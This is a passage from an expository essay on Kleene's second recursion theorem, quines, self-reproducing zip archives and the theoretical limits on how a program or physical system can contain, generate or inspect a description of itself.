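Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short 1938 note, without naming it, as Moschovakis (2010) recounts in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. The note is about ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past infinity. On the next page, Kleene used the theorem to prove that there is a longest stretch of ordinals, starting from 0, that can have constructive notations. He always referred to it as "the recursion theorem". The logician Hartley Rogers seems to have added "second" in 1967, to distinguish it from another theorem of Kleene's about recursive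 definitions. When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. Moschovakis suspects that he may have been joking, and that similar results in another formal system, the lambda calculus, may have guided him.

### Fixing an input in advance

The s-m-n theorem turns a program with two inputs into a program with one. For example, the Python program `print(x + int(input()))` adds two numbers. It needs the first number stored under the name x, and it reads the second from the keyboard. To fix the first number at 5, we put an instruction in front:

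```
x = 5; print(x + int(input()))
```

The new program needs only the second number, and on the input 3 it prints 8. We didn't have to run the old program to write the new one, or even understand it. A routine can therefore do the same with any two-input program p and any value x. If we call the routine S, then S(p, x) is a program text, and

S(p, x)(y) = p(x, y).

In Python, S writes `x = `, then the value of x (in quotation marks if it is a string), then a semicolon and a space, and then p.

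The general theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states it, covers fixing the first m inputs of a program and leaving the other n open, which explains the name. S always finishes, even if p would run forever, because it only edits the text of p. Jones calls S a program specialiser and notes that programmers use more sophisticated versions to make programs faster.

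The value that S puts in front of p can be any text, including p's own, so S(p, p) is a program that runs p with p's text as its first input.

### The proof

The proof needs two definitions and a check:

1. p(x, y) = Q(S(x, x), y)
2. e = S(p, p)
3. e(y) = S(p, p)(y) = p(p, y) = Q(S(p, p), y) = Q(e, y)

In line 1, p receives x and y, builds the text S(x, x), and then carries out the task Q on that text and y. We can write such a program because S and Q are both computable. In line 2, we fix the first input of p at p's own text and call the result e.

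Line 3 shows that e has the required property. The first step replaces e with S(p, p), by line 2. The second uses the equation for S, with p as both the program and the fixed value. The third is line 1 with p in place of x, and the last uses line 2 again to turn S(p, p) back into e.

We can write e without already having it, even though e appears on both sides of the equation e(y) = Q(e, y). We first write p, which requires only Q and S. The x in line 1 stands for whatever text p receives, and p contains no reference to e or to itself. The finished p is a definite string of symbols, and S turns that string into e. Von Neumann avoided circularity in the same way, by choosing the plan last.

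Fenner (2024) stresses in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that no Turing machine starts with its own description on its tape. A programmer can write as if it did, but the machine must first compute the description. For e, this means computing S(p, p).

The proof also doesn't use a universal machine, as Jones notes, because p edits the text it receives without running it. He carries out the construction in TINY, a language without loops or tests that is far too weak to express a universal machine. Programs need an interpreter for many tasks, but not for obtaining their own text.

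### Two worked programs

To write p in Python, we start with an instruction that replaces x with S(x, x):

`x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x`

After it we put the instructions for Q, which can now use the name x for the new text. The simplest choice is Q(x, y) = x, for which the instruction is `print(x)`. This makes p 41 characters long:

```
x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; print(x)
```

Applying S to p and p gives e, which has 90 characters:

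```
x = 'x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; print(x)'; x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; print(x)
```

The first instruction in e stores the 41 characters of p in x. The second joins `x = `, a quoted copy of p, a semicolon and a space, and p again, which gives the 90 characters of e. The third prints them. (These counts leave out the line break that ends both the file and the printout.) So e is a quine with the usual two parts, and finding it took no ingenuity, because we only had to put `print(x)` into the proof.

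For the second case, let Q(x, y) be the length of x plus y. The instruction is `print(len(x) + int(input()))`, and e becomes

```
x = 'x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; print(len(x) + int(input()))'; x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; print(len(x) + int(input()))
```

This program has 130 characters, and on the input 3 it prints 133. The number 130 doesn't appear in it. The program builds its own text, counts the characters and adds the input.

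The two programs differ only in their last instruction, which could be almost anything. With `print(1 if input() == x else 0)`, the program prints 1 if someone types its exact text and 0 otherwise. Fenner and Jones both use this example.

Q can also run the text it receives, if it includes an interpreter. Suppose Q(x, y) is 1 when y is 0, and otherwise is y times the output of program x on y − 1. Then e(0) = 1 and e(y) = y × e(y − 1), so e(4) = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A definition like this, which uses smaller cases of the function it defines, is called recursive. The theorem is named for making such definitions available in any language it applies to, including that of Turing machines, which have no built-in way to call themselves.

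The theorem doesn't guarantee that e will be fast, or even that it will stop. Jones reports that when he and his colleagues computed y × (y − 1) × ... × 1 in this way, the time grew exponentially with y, because the interpreter had to interpret itself at y levels. In experiments with Moss's two-symbol language, programs for small tasks took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to build their own text before they read their input. Even if Q(x, y) = y, so that the program only has to return its input, it still builds its text first and then discards it. If Q(x, y) is the output of x on y, the theorem's equation becomes e(y) = e(y). Every program satisfies this equation, but the one the proof constructs runs forever.

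### Rogers's fixed-point form

Rogers proved a closely related theorem about changing programs. Let f be a computable function that turns every program text into a program text and always finishes. Then there is a program e such that, for every y,

e(y) = f(e)(y).

Programs e and f(e) compute the same function, but their texts can differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives the example of a function that adds 1 to a program's number. No number equals the next one, but for some e, programs e and e + 1 compute the same function.

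In ordinary programming languages, each form follows from the other, and Fenner gives both proofs. To get Rogers's form from Kleene's, let Q(x, y) be the output of the program f(x) on y. To get Kleene's form from Rogers's, take a program q that computes Q, and let f(x) = S(q, x). Rogers's theorem then gives an e with

e(y) = S(q, e)(y) = Q(e, y).

Fenner notes that some authors confuse Kleene's theorem with Rogers's form. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, for example, states Rogers's form as Kleene's theorem. It gets a quine by letting f turn each text x into a program that prints x. The theorem gives a program e that behaves like f(e). Since f(e) prints the text e, e prints its own text. *The Recursion Theorem* uses a similar f to construct a program that returns its input followed by its own text.

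But a program can satisfy Rogers's equation without having a description of itself or any way to produce one. Suppose f adds the comment `# hi` on a new line at the end of a program. Python ignores comments, so every program behaves like its changed version, and even `print(5)` satisfies the equation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* informally says that e "knows its own index", but the equation doesn't imply this. In the quine example, the self-description comes from the choice of f, which turns a program's text into data for another program.

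Kleene's form makes the text e an input to the task, so it is the better basis for claims about self-description. If the task is to return that input, the equation itself requires e to print its own text. In some unusual programming systems, Rogers's form holds but Kleene's does not, and Rogers's form alone doesn't guarantee a quine in such a system.

### "Some program can" and "this program does"

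Given a task, Kleene's theorem provides a program for it. The theorem does not imply that every program can access its own text. `print(5)` can't, and neither can Double unless someone supplies its number. To get a program that uses its own text, we have to construct a new one, and the text it uses is that of the new program. The 90-character quine was built from the 41-character program p, but it prints its own 90 characters.

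A program can even satisfy Kleene's equation without using its own description. Here is another program that prints its length plus its input:

```
print(int(input()) + 24)
```

The shorter program has 24 characters, and on the input 3 it correctly prints 27. It satisfies the equation as well as the 130-character program does, but it never builds its text or counts anything, because whoever wrote it counted the characters and typed in the answer. Jones points out that the program e for a given task need not be unique. The outputs alone may not show whether a program computed a fact about itself or had it written in.

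The 130-character program doesn't check itself either. If we add a space and the comment `# hi` at the end, the file has 135 characters, but on the input 3 it still prints 133. As with the earlier quine, a comment added in only one place doesn't appear in the text the program builds. The description was correct before only because we constructed it together with the program.

Someone who edits a self-describing program therefore has to rebuild it, but a computer can do the rebuilding. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) separates the theorem's claim that a suitable program exists for every task from its claim that an algorithm can construct that program. The paper compares this algorithm to a transpiler, which translates one source code into another. The algorithm takes a program that expects its own source code as an extra input and produces one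 that doesn't need to be given the code.

The paper describes two such tools, PyReflect and NixReflect, which also work for groups of programs that use one another's texts. The group case relies on an extension of the theorem by the logician Raymond Smullyan. In Fenner's version for two programs, each program carries out its own task on both texts. Each can compute both texts when it runs, so neither has to contain a finished copy of the other.

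### Systems in which the program exists but no method finds it

In Python, both parts of the theorem hold, because we can construct e by following the proof. In more abstract *programming systems*, one part can hold without the other. Such a system is a numbered list of programs that covers all the partial computable functions, together with an interpreter that can run any program on the list. It does not have to include a computable routine S for fixing inputs.

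Without S, the theorem can fail. In ordinary languages every computable function has infinitely many programs, since we can always add a step and then undo it. But in 1958 the logician Richard Friedberg constructed a list in which every partial computable function appears exactly once. Let Q(x, y) be the output of program number x + 1 on y, which the interpreter can compute. Kleene's theorem would then give a program e that behaves like program e + 1, but no two programs on Friedberg's list behave alike. So an interpreter and a program for every computable function are not enough to guarantee the theorem. Practical languages also have S, because a programmer can always put an instruction in front of a program.

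In some systems between Python and Friedberg's list, a suitable e exists for every task, but no algorithm can find it from a description of the task. Searching through the system's programs doesn't work, because we can test each one on only finitely many inputs, and confirming that e(y) = Q(e, y) requires knowing that the two sides agree on infinitely many.

Case and Moelius (2011) define program self-reference by this weaker, possibly non-constructive form of the theorem. They say that e, "in a sense", makes a copy of itself and then uses the copy to perform its task, and that such programs have "usable self-knowledge". The qualifier is needed because the equation fixes only what e outputs, and the 24-character program satisfies its equation without making any copy.

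Case and Moelius then ask what a programming system needs besides self-reference. James Royer had already answered this for the constructive form of the theorem. His result is about control structures, which are ways of combining programs into new ones. For example, if-then-else runs one of two programs depending on the result of a third. According to *Machine Self-Reference*, a web page by Case, neither if-then-else nor self-reference can be built from the other alone, but together they can be used to build any control structure. Case and Moelius call such a pair complementary.

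If-then-else is also *denotational*, meaning that what the combined program computes depends only on what its parts compute, not on how they are written. Case and Moelius prove that no property involving denotational control structures is complementary to the non-constructive form. So if-then-else completes a system that has a method for constructing self-referential programs, but it is not enough when we know only that those programs exist. Case and Moelius do find other control structures that are complementary to the non-constructive form, some so close to denotational that they suggest the name "quasi-denotational".

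These systems are far from anything programmers use, but they show what each part of the theorem depends on. That e exists and that there is a method for constructing it are separate claims, and neither implies that a program we already have is such an e.

Case also applies the theorem to the regress argument. *Machine Self-Reference* pictures a robot with a transparent front, standing before a mirror and a board. The robot sees its whole program in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal. Case argues that the robot can have complete low-level knowledge of itself without an infinite regress, because the copy is outside the robot. A program without a mirror can build the copy by a process that Case compares to the reproduction of a single-celled organism. The Python examples have no board, and the finished copy ends up in the memory of the computer running the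 program.

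## What it means for a system to contain a description of itself

Case's robot gets a complete description of itself, but on a board beside it. Whether a system like this *contains* its description depends on what we mean by "contain". People who argue about self-models use the word in at least four ways:

- A system *displays* its description if one part of it is a complete copy, written out in full.
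- A system *generates* its description if it can produce a complete copy by running.
- A system *encodes* itself if one part of it is a short name or code that determines the whole, given a rule for reading it.
- A system *consults* itself if it can inspect its own parts or follow a pointer back to them.

The regress argument assumes that (1) a model shows every detail of its system, (2) the model is a proper part of the system, (3) the model has different marks for different details, and (4) the system has finitely many details. Which premise fails, if any, depends on which of these four things the system does.

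### Why no finite text displays itself

For texts, we only need to compare lengths. Suppose a text s contains a complete copy of itself, with some text u before the copy and some text v after it. Then s = usv, and counting characters gives

length of s = length of u + length of s + length of v.

So u and v are empty, and the copy is the whole text rather than a proper part of it. Double, for example, has 87 characters. Any text that contains all of Double plus anything else has at least 88, so it isn't Double. Scattering the characters of the copy through the text doesn't change the count, and adding quotation marks increases it.

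An infinite text can be a proper part of itself, because we can't subtract an infinite length from both sides. For example, an endless row of a's is one a followed by an endless row of a's. Royce's England contains itself in a similar way. But for finite systems that display their descriptions, all four premises apply and the regress argument is correct.

John Case accepts this. In his lecture slides, *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness*, he draws a machine M that contains a model of M, which contains a model of the model, and so on. He concludes that M can't contain a model of itself, because nothing with an infinite series inside it is a machine. The robot avoids the regress because its copy is outside it, which means giving up premise 2. The board in the slides is also expandable, so there is always room for the whole copy.

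Later in the slides, Case attaches the mirror and board to the robot's transparent front, to make the robot more like a person reflecting on their own thoughts. He points out that the mirror and board are now part of the new robot. This brings back the regress argument, because although the board can still show everything in the old robot, a complete picture of the new one would have to include the board and everything on it. Case calls human self-reflection "less complete" than the machine's, noting that we can't see our own neurons or the chemistry of our synapses.

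### A quine before and after it runs

A quine generates its description. Here again is the 70-character quine in Python:

```
b = 'print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)'
print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)
```

Before the program runs, its only long quotation is the string b, which quotes part B (the second line) and none of part A. If we treat the string as a map of the program, premise 1 is false because most of part A is missing.

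When the quine runs, it prints 70 more characters on the screen, which describe the program completely. The program and its printout together have 140 characters, but the printout describes only the program. To display a description of both, we would need another 140 characters, bringing the total to 280.

We could continue this series indefinitely, but we don't have to, because the quine's printout is accurate even if nobody describes it. Royce's first map, by contrast, is accurate only if all the later maps exist too. Premise 2 therefore doesn't hold for a generated description, because the description is not part of the system it describes. The text that Kleene's construction puts in the program's own memory is also not part of the system it describes, though an account of the program's full state would have to include that memory.

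A system also doesn't have to generate its whole description at once. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* compares self-models to lazy data structures, which compute each item only when it is needed. For example, the rule "start at 0 and keep adding 2" represents every even number in a few words. Such a model can represent a world larger than itself, even one that includes the model. But some questions about that world have no computable answer, and others take longer to answer than the model's user can wait.

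### An archive that unpacks to itself

In 2010 the programmer Russ Cox published r.zip, a zip file that contains only one file, an identical r.zip. Anyone who opens that copy finds another, and so on without end. Cox explains how it works in research!rsc's *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010). Erling Ellingsen, who made a similar file, defines this kind of file on the web page steike as a zip file that "contains an exact copy of itself".

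The inner r.zip is exactly as long as the outer one, so by the length argument it can't be a proper part of it. Here "contains" means "unpacks to". A zip file is really a list of instructions for rebuilding other files, and Cox needed only two kinds of instruction. One writes the next few symbols just as they are, and the other repeats the last few symbols of the output. Let L4 mean "write the next four symbols", R4 mean "repeat the last four" and L0 mean "write nothing", and count each of these as one symbol. This is Cox's simplified archive:

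| Symbols in the archive | What they do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| L0 L0 L0 | write nothing, three times | nothing |
| L4 L0 L0 L0 L4 | write the last four of these symbols | L0 L0 L0 L4 |
| R4 | repeat the last four symbols of output | L0 L0 L0 L4 |
| L4 R4 L4 R4 L4 | write the last four of these symbols | R4 L4 R4 L4 |
| R4 | repeat the last four symbols of output | R4 L4 R4 L4 |
| L4 L0 L0 L0 L0 | write the last four of these symbols | L0 L0 L0 L0 |

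The first and last columns, read from top to bottom, contain the same 20 symbols. The output of a program of the form `print «hello»` was always eight characters shorter than the program. Quotation loses symbols here too, because each L4 instruction takes up five symbols and writes four. The three L4 instructions lose one symbol each, and so do the three L0 instructions. But each R4 instruction takes up one symbol and writes four, so the two R4 instructions gain six symbols and make up for the loss.

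A real zip file also stores a checksum for each file packed inside it, a number calculated from the file's contents that the unpacking program uses to detect damage. In r.zip the packed file is the archive itself, so the checksum depends on a file that includes the checksum. There are only about four billion possible values, and Cox had a program try them in turn until one worked. Van Mello and Audenaert (2024) warn in *A Generator for Recursive Zip Files* that some archives may have no value that works. A reader of Cox's post suggested avoiding the search by choosing the checksum first and then adjusting four spare bytes elsewhere in the file to match it.

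An archive that contains a copy of itself is nested only as deep as it has been unpacked. One reader's web browser was set to open downloaded archives automatically, so it kept opening each new copy. The reader stopped it after 963 rounds, when the copies took up 3.8 megabytes. The unpacking could have continued forever, but at every moment there were finitely many copies, all from one small file.

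Royce's maps get smaller at each step, while Cox's archives stay the same size. Another reader made a compressed file with a 32-byte block that doubles each time someone unpacks it, so each copy is larger than the one it came from. Van Mello and Audenaert describe pairs of archives that unpack to each other. The two archives in a pair cannot each contain the other as a proper part, because each would then have to be shorter than the other.

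### Codes, names and blueprints

In *Undecidability everywhere?*, written in 1995, the physicist Karl Svozil agrees that no finite description can have itself as a proper part. But he thinks a system can contain a complete "blueprint" of itself, because the code for an object can be smaller than the object and fit inside it. Svozil also makes both claims in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, written with Calude, Campbell and others, where a description means an algorithm that the system could use to simulate itself.

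Von Neumann's machine shows how a part can determine the whole. If the machine has 10,000 cells and its plan has the minimum of 20,012, the whole has 30,012 cells, which is 10,000 more than the plan has marks. The plan still determines all 30,012 cells if we read it by the rule "build what the plan describes, then attach a copy of the plan". This rule uses each mark twice, as part of an instruction and as something to copy, so premise 3 is false, as it was for the farmer's furrows.

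Sipper and Reggia (2001), in *Go Forth*, compare a system's plan of itself to a blueprint of an architect's studio that is kept in that studio. The blueprint doesn't have to show itself if it shows a photocopier, because the builders can then copy the blueprint and put the copy in the new studio.

The quine can be read the same way, since its 31-character string determines all 70 characters of the program. The string's twelfth character, a comma, stands for both the 17th and 50th characters of the program.

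The rule for reading the code matters as much as the code. The word "Double" has six letters and stands for an 87-character program, but it is useful only to someone who already has the program. If we allowed any rule at all, a single symbol could stand for any system, and the rule would contain all the information, so we have to fix the rule before we choose the system. Python's rules meet this requirement because nobody designed them for this particular quine.

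Once the rule for decoding is fixed, some strings have no shorter code, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. A system can therefore encode itself in one of its parts only if the rest of it is predictable from that part. A machine that carries its own plan meets this condition, because the plan and the rule determine the rest of the machine.

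When something follows a pattern, its code can be far shorter than the thing itself. Case's slides give an extreme example. For any computable function H, however fast it grows, Kleene's theorem gives a program e that works out its own size s in bits, calculates H(s), and accepts exactly the whole numbers from 0 to H(s). If s is 1,000 and H(s) is 2 to the power s, e determines a set with more than 10³⁰¹ members, far too many to list inside e.

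Svozil's other example of a code, a book about electromagnetism, is less convincing. The book's ink and paper obey the laws printed in it, so in one sense the book describes itself. But those laws don't determine which words are on page 40 or where each fibre of the paper lies. Working that out would also require a complete description of the book at some earlier time. The book therefore avoids the regress because premise 1 doesn't hold for it. *On self-reference and self-description* (Svozil, 2000) similarly uses "blueprint" to mean a complete set of laws governing the universe, whereas von Neumann's plan lists the state of every cell in one machine.

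### Pointers and self-inspection

Cox's favourite self-reproducing program is a file with one line:

```
#!/bin/cat
```

On Unix-like systems, a first line of this kind names the program that should handle the file. Here that program is `cat`, which prints any file it receives, including this one. One of Cox's readers preferred `10 LIST`, which uses the BASIC command for printing whatever program is in memory. The *CSci 301 Lecture Notes* explain how other programs can do something similar. When the operating system starts a program, it copies the program into memory and can also give the program the location of that copy. The program can then read itself and make any number of copies.

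Each of these programs uses its own text, so none needs a separate description. Every character stands for itself, as in Lewis Carroll's story, where a country is used as its own map. Premise 2, that the model is a proper part of the system, is false here because the model is the whole system. A pointer to the program also takes up the same space however long the program is, but it doesn't encode the program. If someone deletes the program, the pointer isn't enough to recover it.

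A pointer also reflects changes to the file. If we add the line `# hi` to Cox's file, `cat` prints that line too. When we added the same comment to only the second line of the quine, the printout omitted it, because the quine prints the text it was designed to have rather than its current text.

*Theoretical Background*, part of NASA's study of a self-copying lunar factory, draws the same distinction for machines. A machine's stored description may be out of date, but an inspection would reveal the machine's present structure. A machine with both could compare them and, in some cases, repair itself. It could also copy itself from either one. A copy based on the inspection would include any changes to the machine since it was built.

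The study also describes a machine that the researcher Laing designed in the 1970s to copy itself without a stored description. The machine first builds a small analyser, which moves over the machine, identifies each component and reports back. A part of a machine can examine the whole one piece at a time, which is the study's answer to the popular objection that a part can't comprehend the whole. However, if the machine stores the complete report in its own memory, the report can't describe everything in that memory. The machine could avoid this problem by copying each component as soon as the analyser identifies it.

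Inspecting a system can also change it. In *Undecidability everywhere?*, Svozil describes a machine with three states, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and three keys with the same numbers. Pressing a key puts the machine into the state with that number. The display shows 1 if the machine was already in that state, and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose we know how the machine works but not which state it is in, and we press key 1. If the display shows 0, the machine was in state 2 or 3. But it is now in state 1 either way, so we can't find out which by testing it further, even though we have a complete description of its design.

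Calude and colleagues conclude that a system can't in general get its own description by inspecting itself, although it can contain one that something else has supplied. They also cite E. Mark Gold's proof from the 1960s that any program trying to work out rules from examples of their outputs will fail to find some computable rule.

These results don't show that every inspection must fail. `cat` reads Cox's file without changing it, and Laing assumed that the analyser could identify every component. In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) grants that in classical physics the disturbance could in principle be as small as we like. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because any measurement exchanges at least one quantum with the thing it measures. So a machine may be able to inspect itself completely if its designer plans for it, but we can't assume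 that every machine can.

### Is the regress baseless?

Freitas and Merkle call the infinite regress baseless in their book, but nearly the same sentence appears earlier in *Theoretical Background*, a section of NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), which was published in proceedings that Freitas co-edited. The reason given in both places is that a machine can contain just part of its description and infer the rest, as Thatcher's machine did.

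Giving this reason means conceding that the machine doesn't start with a complete description inside it. The regress argument proves this for displayed copies, so "baseless" is too strong a word for it in that case. But the NASA study was a reply to people who used the regress to argue that a machine could never copy itself. Thatcher's machine is a counterexample to that claim. It has to obtain a complete description, but doesn't have to display one from the start.

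Freitas and Merkle mention Case's robot immediately after giving their verdict, even though Case accepts in his slides that the regress applies to models inside a machine. The two positions do not really conflict, because under both a 70-character program can print all 70 of its characters but cannot contain a 70-character quotation as a proper part. Svozil's position is also consistent with this. In 1995 he used "contain" for short codes, but the 2016 paper says a system can represent a complete theory of itself "within this very system". Its example is a program that outputs its own number whatever its input, and so generates its description as a quine does.

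On these points, the three positions differ mainly over what "contain" means. Even with a definition of "contain", we still have to decide what counts as part of the system. Case's board held a complete description while it stood beside the robot, but the same marks became incomplete when he made the board part of the robot. This may not matter to someone building a second robot, who needs the design but can leave the new board blank. Someone who wants to know what the first robot will do next may also need to know what is written on its board.

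## What a program's self-description leaves out

A running program has something like the robot's board. While the 70-character quine prints its text, the computer tracks which instruction comes next, holds an unfinished line of output and has a pattern of voltages in its circuits. The finished printout shows none of these.

A quine gives only the program's text. It leaves out the registers (small stores inside the processor), the main memory and the voltages, which matter a great deal for some purposes. This limits how far a critic can use a quine to refute the regress argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they act on. Such agents "must rely on models that fit within the modeled environment", and that environment includes the agent's memory as well as its text.

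The critic can reply that every description stops somewhere. A list of voltages leaves out the electrons, and a list of electrons leaves out the atoms they move among. If omitting a lower level made a description incomplete, no description would be complete, and the omission would be no more a defect in quines than in maps or blueprints.

This reply works for the voltages but not for the memory. Anyone who has Double's state can work out its next state without mentioning voltages. Many patterns of voltage could store the same values of n and t, and which pattern is used doesn't affect what Double does as long as the computer works properly. This is a good reason to stop at the state, but not at the text, because the text alone doesn't determine what happens next.

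The gap is widest in programs that learn. A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by adjustable weights. The text of a program that trains one specifies how the units work and how training changes the weights. The same program would produce different weights if it used different training photographs, so to find out why the trained network mistook a particular cat for a dog, we have to look at the weights in memory.

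### Adding the interpreter

A quine also leaves out its interpreter. Nothing in the 70 characters explains what `print` or `repr` does, and the text has the right effect only if something outside it supplies the right meanings. In Python 2, an older version of the language, the first line of the quine's printout is

```
('b =', '\'print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)\'')
```

Python 2 treats the parentheses after `print` as part of what it should print, so it prints the two items as a bracketed pair. The same 70 characters are a quine in Python 3 but not in Python 2. The shorter Waterloo quine has only one item in its parentheses and works in both.

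Even machine code, the bytes a processor executes directly, needs something to read it. *Self-Printing Machine Code* discusses a 12-byte program that reads its own bytes from memory and writes them out. The processor fetches the bytes, decodes them and changes its own state accordingly, so we can treat the bytes as the program text and the processor as the interpreter. On that view, the program can count as a quine even though it has no source code to print.

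We could add the interpreter's description to the quine. Kleene's theorem allows this because the standard Python interpreter is a finite program written in C, so "print your own text, followed by the text of the Python interpreter" is a computable task. We could also add the text of a program that translates C into machine code and a circuit diagram of the processor. If these additions have k characters in total, a two-part quine grows by about 2k characters, and one that uses `exec` by about k. There is no regress, because none of the added texts describes or depends on the quine.

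We can add texts to a program's self-description to explain how to read the earlier ones, but no added text can fix how to read the last one. Suppose the last text is a Python interpreter written in Python, which carries out a print instruction by using `print` itself. On a computer where `print` writes everything backwards, programs run through this interpreter would print backwards too. The interpreter's text fits this computer and an ordinary one equally well, so a reader needs a rule from outside the text to tell which of them it describes.

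A program's self-description also leaves out the running of the program. A circuit diagram of a processor doesn't carry out instructions, and adding it to the quine only gives the real processor more to read. A description can be complete without running, just as a map of England can be complete without oaks growing on it. Von Neumann's plan likewise lists the state of every cell in his machine but not the rules by which cells change. The new machine works because its cells already follow those rules. In a grid with different rules, the same plan might produce nothing useful.

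### Counting the states

Memory is harder to include than the interpreter, because it changes. A machine with three on/off switches has eight states. Suppose the first two switches are meant to record the state of all three. They have only four settings, and each setting occurs in two states, which differ in the third switch. Any rule for reading the two switches gives one answer for each setting, so it is wrong in at least four of the eight states.

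In general, a part with m bits has 2ᵐ settings, and a whole with n bits has 2ⁿ states. Each setting can stand for only one state of the whole, so the part can be right about at most

2ᵐ / 2ⁿ = 1 / 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ

of the states. A self-model that uses every bit of memory except one is right in at most half of them. If it leaves out one byte, which is eight bits, it is right in at most 1 in 256, however large the memory is.

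This limit is stricter than the one on displayed copies, which von Neumann's machine avoids by encoding itself. The counting argument applies to every possible code because it depends only on how many settings the part has, and four settings cannot represent eight different states under any code.

Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. It also implies that observers can't measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and something outside them.

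*Undecidable classical properties of observers* reaches a similar conclusion by an argument about self-reference. A real observer may well make perfect observations of many properties, with a high probability of success, but can't observe whether a given observation was perfect.

### One fixed text and many states

The counting argument doesn't conflict with the recursion theorem, because the theorem concerns a program's text, which stays the same throughout the run. A quine has to reproduce only one string, so it doesn't need a different setting for each of many possibilities. Similarly, a house number painted on a door can stay correct without changing, whereas a display of how many people are in the house needs a different setting for every number it might show.

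A program can also report some of its state. In Kleene's construction, let Q print x and then y, where x is the program's text and y is its input. On the input 3, the resulting program prints its own text and then 3. Just before it starts printing, its state consists of its text, the two stored values and its place in the instructions. The printout gives the text and both values, and a fixed label could give the place. Together they would completely describe the program's state at that moment, but the description is on the screen, outside the state it describes, and that state has changed by the time the program finishes printing.

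When a laptop hibernates, it saves the contents of its memory to disk before switching off, and loads them again when someone turns it back on. The saved copy is complete enough for the laptop to resume its work, but it lies outside the memory it describes.

Being able to find out any given fact about oneself over time is different from representing every fact at once. A program can usually look up any of its variables when it needs to. The three-switch machine can copy the position of its third switch to its first, and its first two switches then show the positions of the third and second, respectively. But this erases the first switch's old position, unless it matched the third. Svozil compares trying to measure a state without disturbing it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself and his horse out of a mire by his own hair.

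### States that follow a pattern

The counting argument assumes that the whole can be in any of its 2ⁿ states. If a machine only ever reaches some of them, a part may be able to keep track of the whole. Suppose a machine has eight switches, the last four are off, and it copies the first four into them:

```
before the copy:  1011 0000
after the copy:   1011 1011
```

After the copy, we can read the last four switches in two ways. The rule "these were the first four, and the rest were off" gives the machine's earlier state. The rule "the first four are the same as these" gives its present state, including the copy itself. The second rule works only while the two halves match, so if the machine changes its first switch, the rule fails until the machine updates the copy. If the halves always matched, the machine would have only 16 possible states instead of 256, and four switches are enough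 to distinguish 16.

Double has a pattern of this kind. When the input is 3, t is always 2 × (3 − n) once Double has set t to 0, so n and the next line determine everything else. This works only if we know the input. When n is 1, for example, t is 4 if the input was 3, but 6 if the input was 4.

With a known input, even a step counter is enough. On the input 1,000,000, Double runs for 3,000,003 steps, which a 22-bit counter can count. Storing n, t and the number of the next line separately would take 44 bits, so the machine and its counter have 66 bits in total. The counter's 22 bits determine all 66, because only about three million of the 2⁶⁶ combinations ever occur. But recovering n and t from the counter requires either a formula or rerunning the program up to that step.

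Outside input breaks such patterns. After seven steps, n is 1 if the input was 3 and 2 if it was 4, so the counter alone no longer determines the state. Each unpredictable bit that a program receives and keeps doubles the number of states it could be in. A program that takes no input can therefore have a short, exact description of its state at every step, but one whose state depends on outside input usually can't unless it also records that input.

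### Self-representation in physical systems

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin ask how far any physical system can represent itself. They use "representation" to mean "a description encoded as classical data", which is broad enough to include a quine's printout.

Fields and colleagues assume a finite system that exchanges information with a finite environment through a boundary. Most of the system's interior takes no direct part in the exchange. The system and environment are not entangled, so each has a definite state of its own. To get meaningful information from the boundary, the system needs an internal standard of comparison, just as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. They call such a standard a quantum reference frame, since any physical standard is a quantum system.

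Their main theorem is that a system can't use a reference frame to determine how large that frame is, how much of the boundary the frame reads, or what the frame does with every possible input. The same limits apply when a system uses one frame to investigate another, and when one of its components investigates another.

The proof for a single frame is close to the counting argument. A frame that reads m bits of the boundary takes more than m bits to implement. In the simplest design, the number grows in proportion to m² log₂ m, which for 8 bits would be about 192. The proof concludes that the frame doesn't have access to enough bits to count its own. This follows if counting means observing each internal bit, but 8 bits are enough to write down the number 192, so someone outside could still supply the total.

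For classical systems, Fields and colleagues get the same result from Moore's older theorem that no finite series of tests with limited precision can determine what a black box does. A box that shows 0 on each of 1,000 button presses might still show 1 on the next. Outside information can help here too. If we knew that the box had at most 1,000 internal states, and that its state alone determined what each press does, then 1,000 zeros in a row would prove that it will show 0 forever, because by then it must have returned to an earlier state.

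Quines are consistent with the theorem. Fields and colleagues state that systems can have models of themselves, but they rule out building a complete self-model from observations or testing one by observation. A quine does neither, because its designer wrote the description together with the program. The quine that printed its old text after we added `# hi` to its second line never tested its self-description.

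A program can, however, open its own file and compare it with the text it generates. This would detect the added comment, but the check covers only the file and relies on the interpreter to read and compare the texts correctly. If someone altered the interpreter to report that any two texts match, the program would pass its own check whatever the file contained. The interpreter serves roughly as the reference frame here, and the check doesn't establish its full behaviour.

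Fields and colleagues also conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and every other system. This goes too far for programs, because a 70-character quine prints its own source without error. The claim is more plausible for systems that have to infer what they are like from their own behaviour. One of the paper's examples is a neural network with a separate component that switches it between training and ordinary use. Each connection's weight affects the signals that pass through it, but no component has access to the whole architecture or to the function the network computes. Any explanation the network gives of its outputs is made without full access to the computations behind them.

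Having the program is not always enough either. Fields and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's text what the program will do on every input. Some programs are still easy to predict. For example, anyone who knows Python can work out what the 70-character quine will print.

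## Self-prediction: why having the description does not give the future

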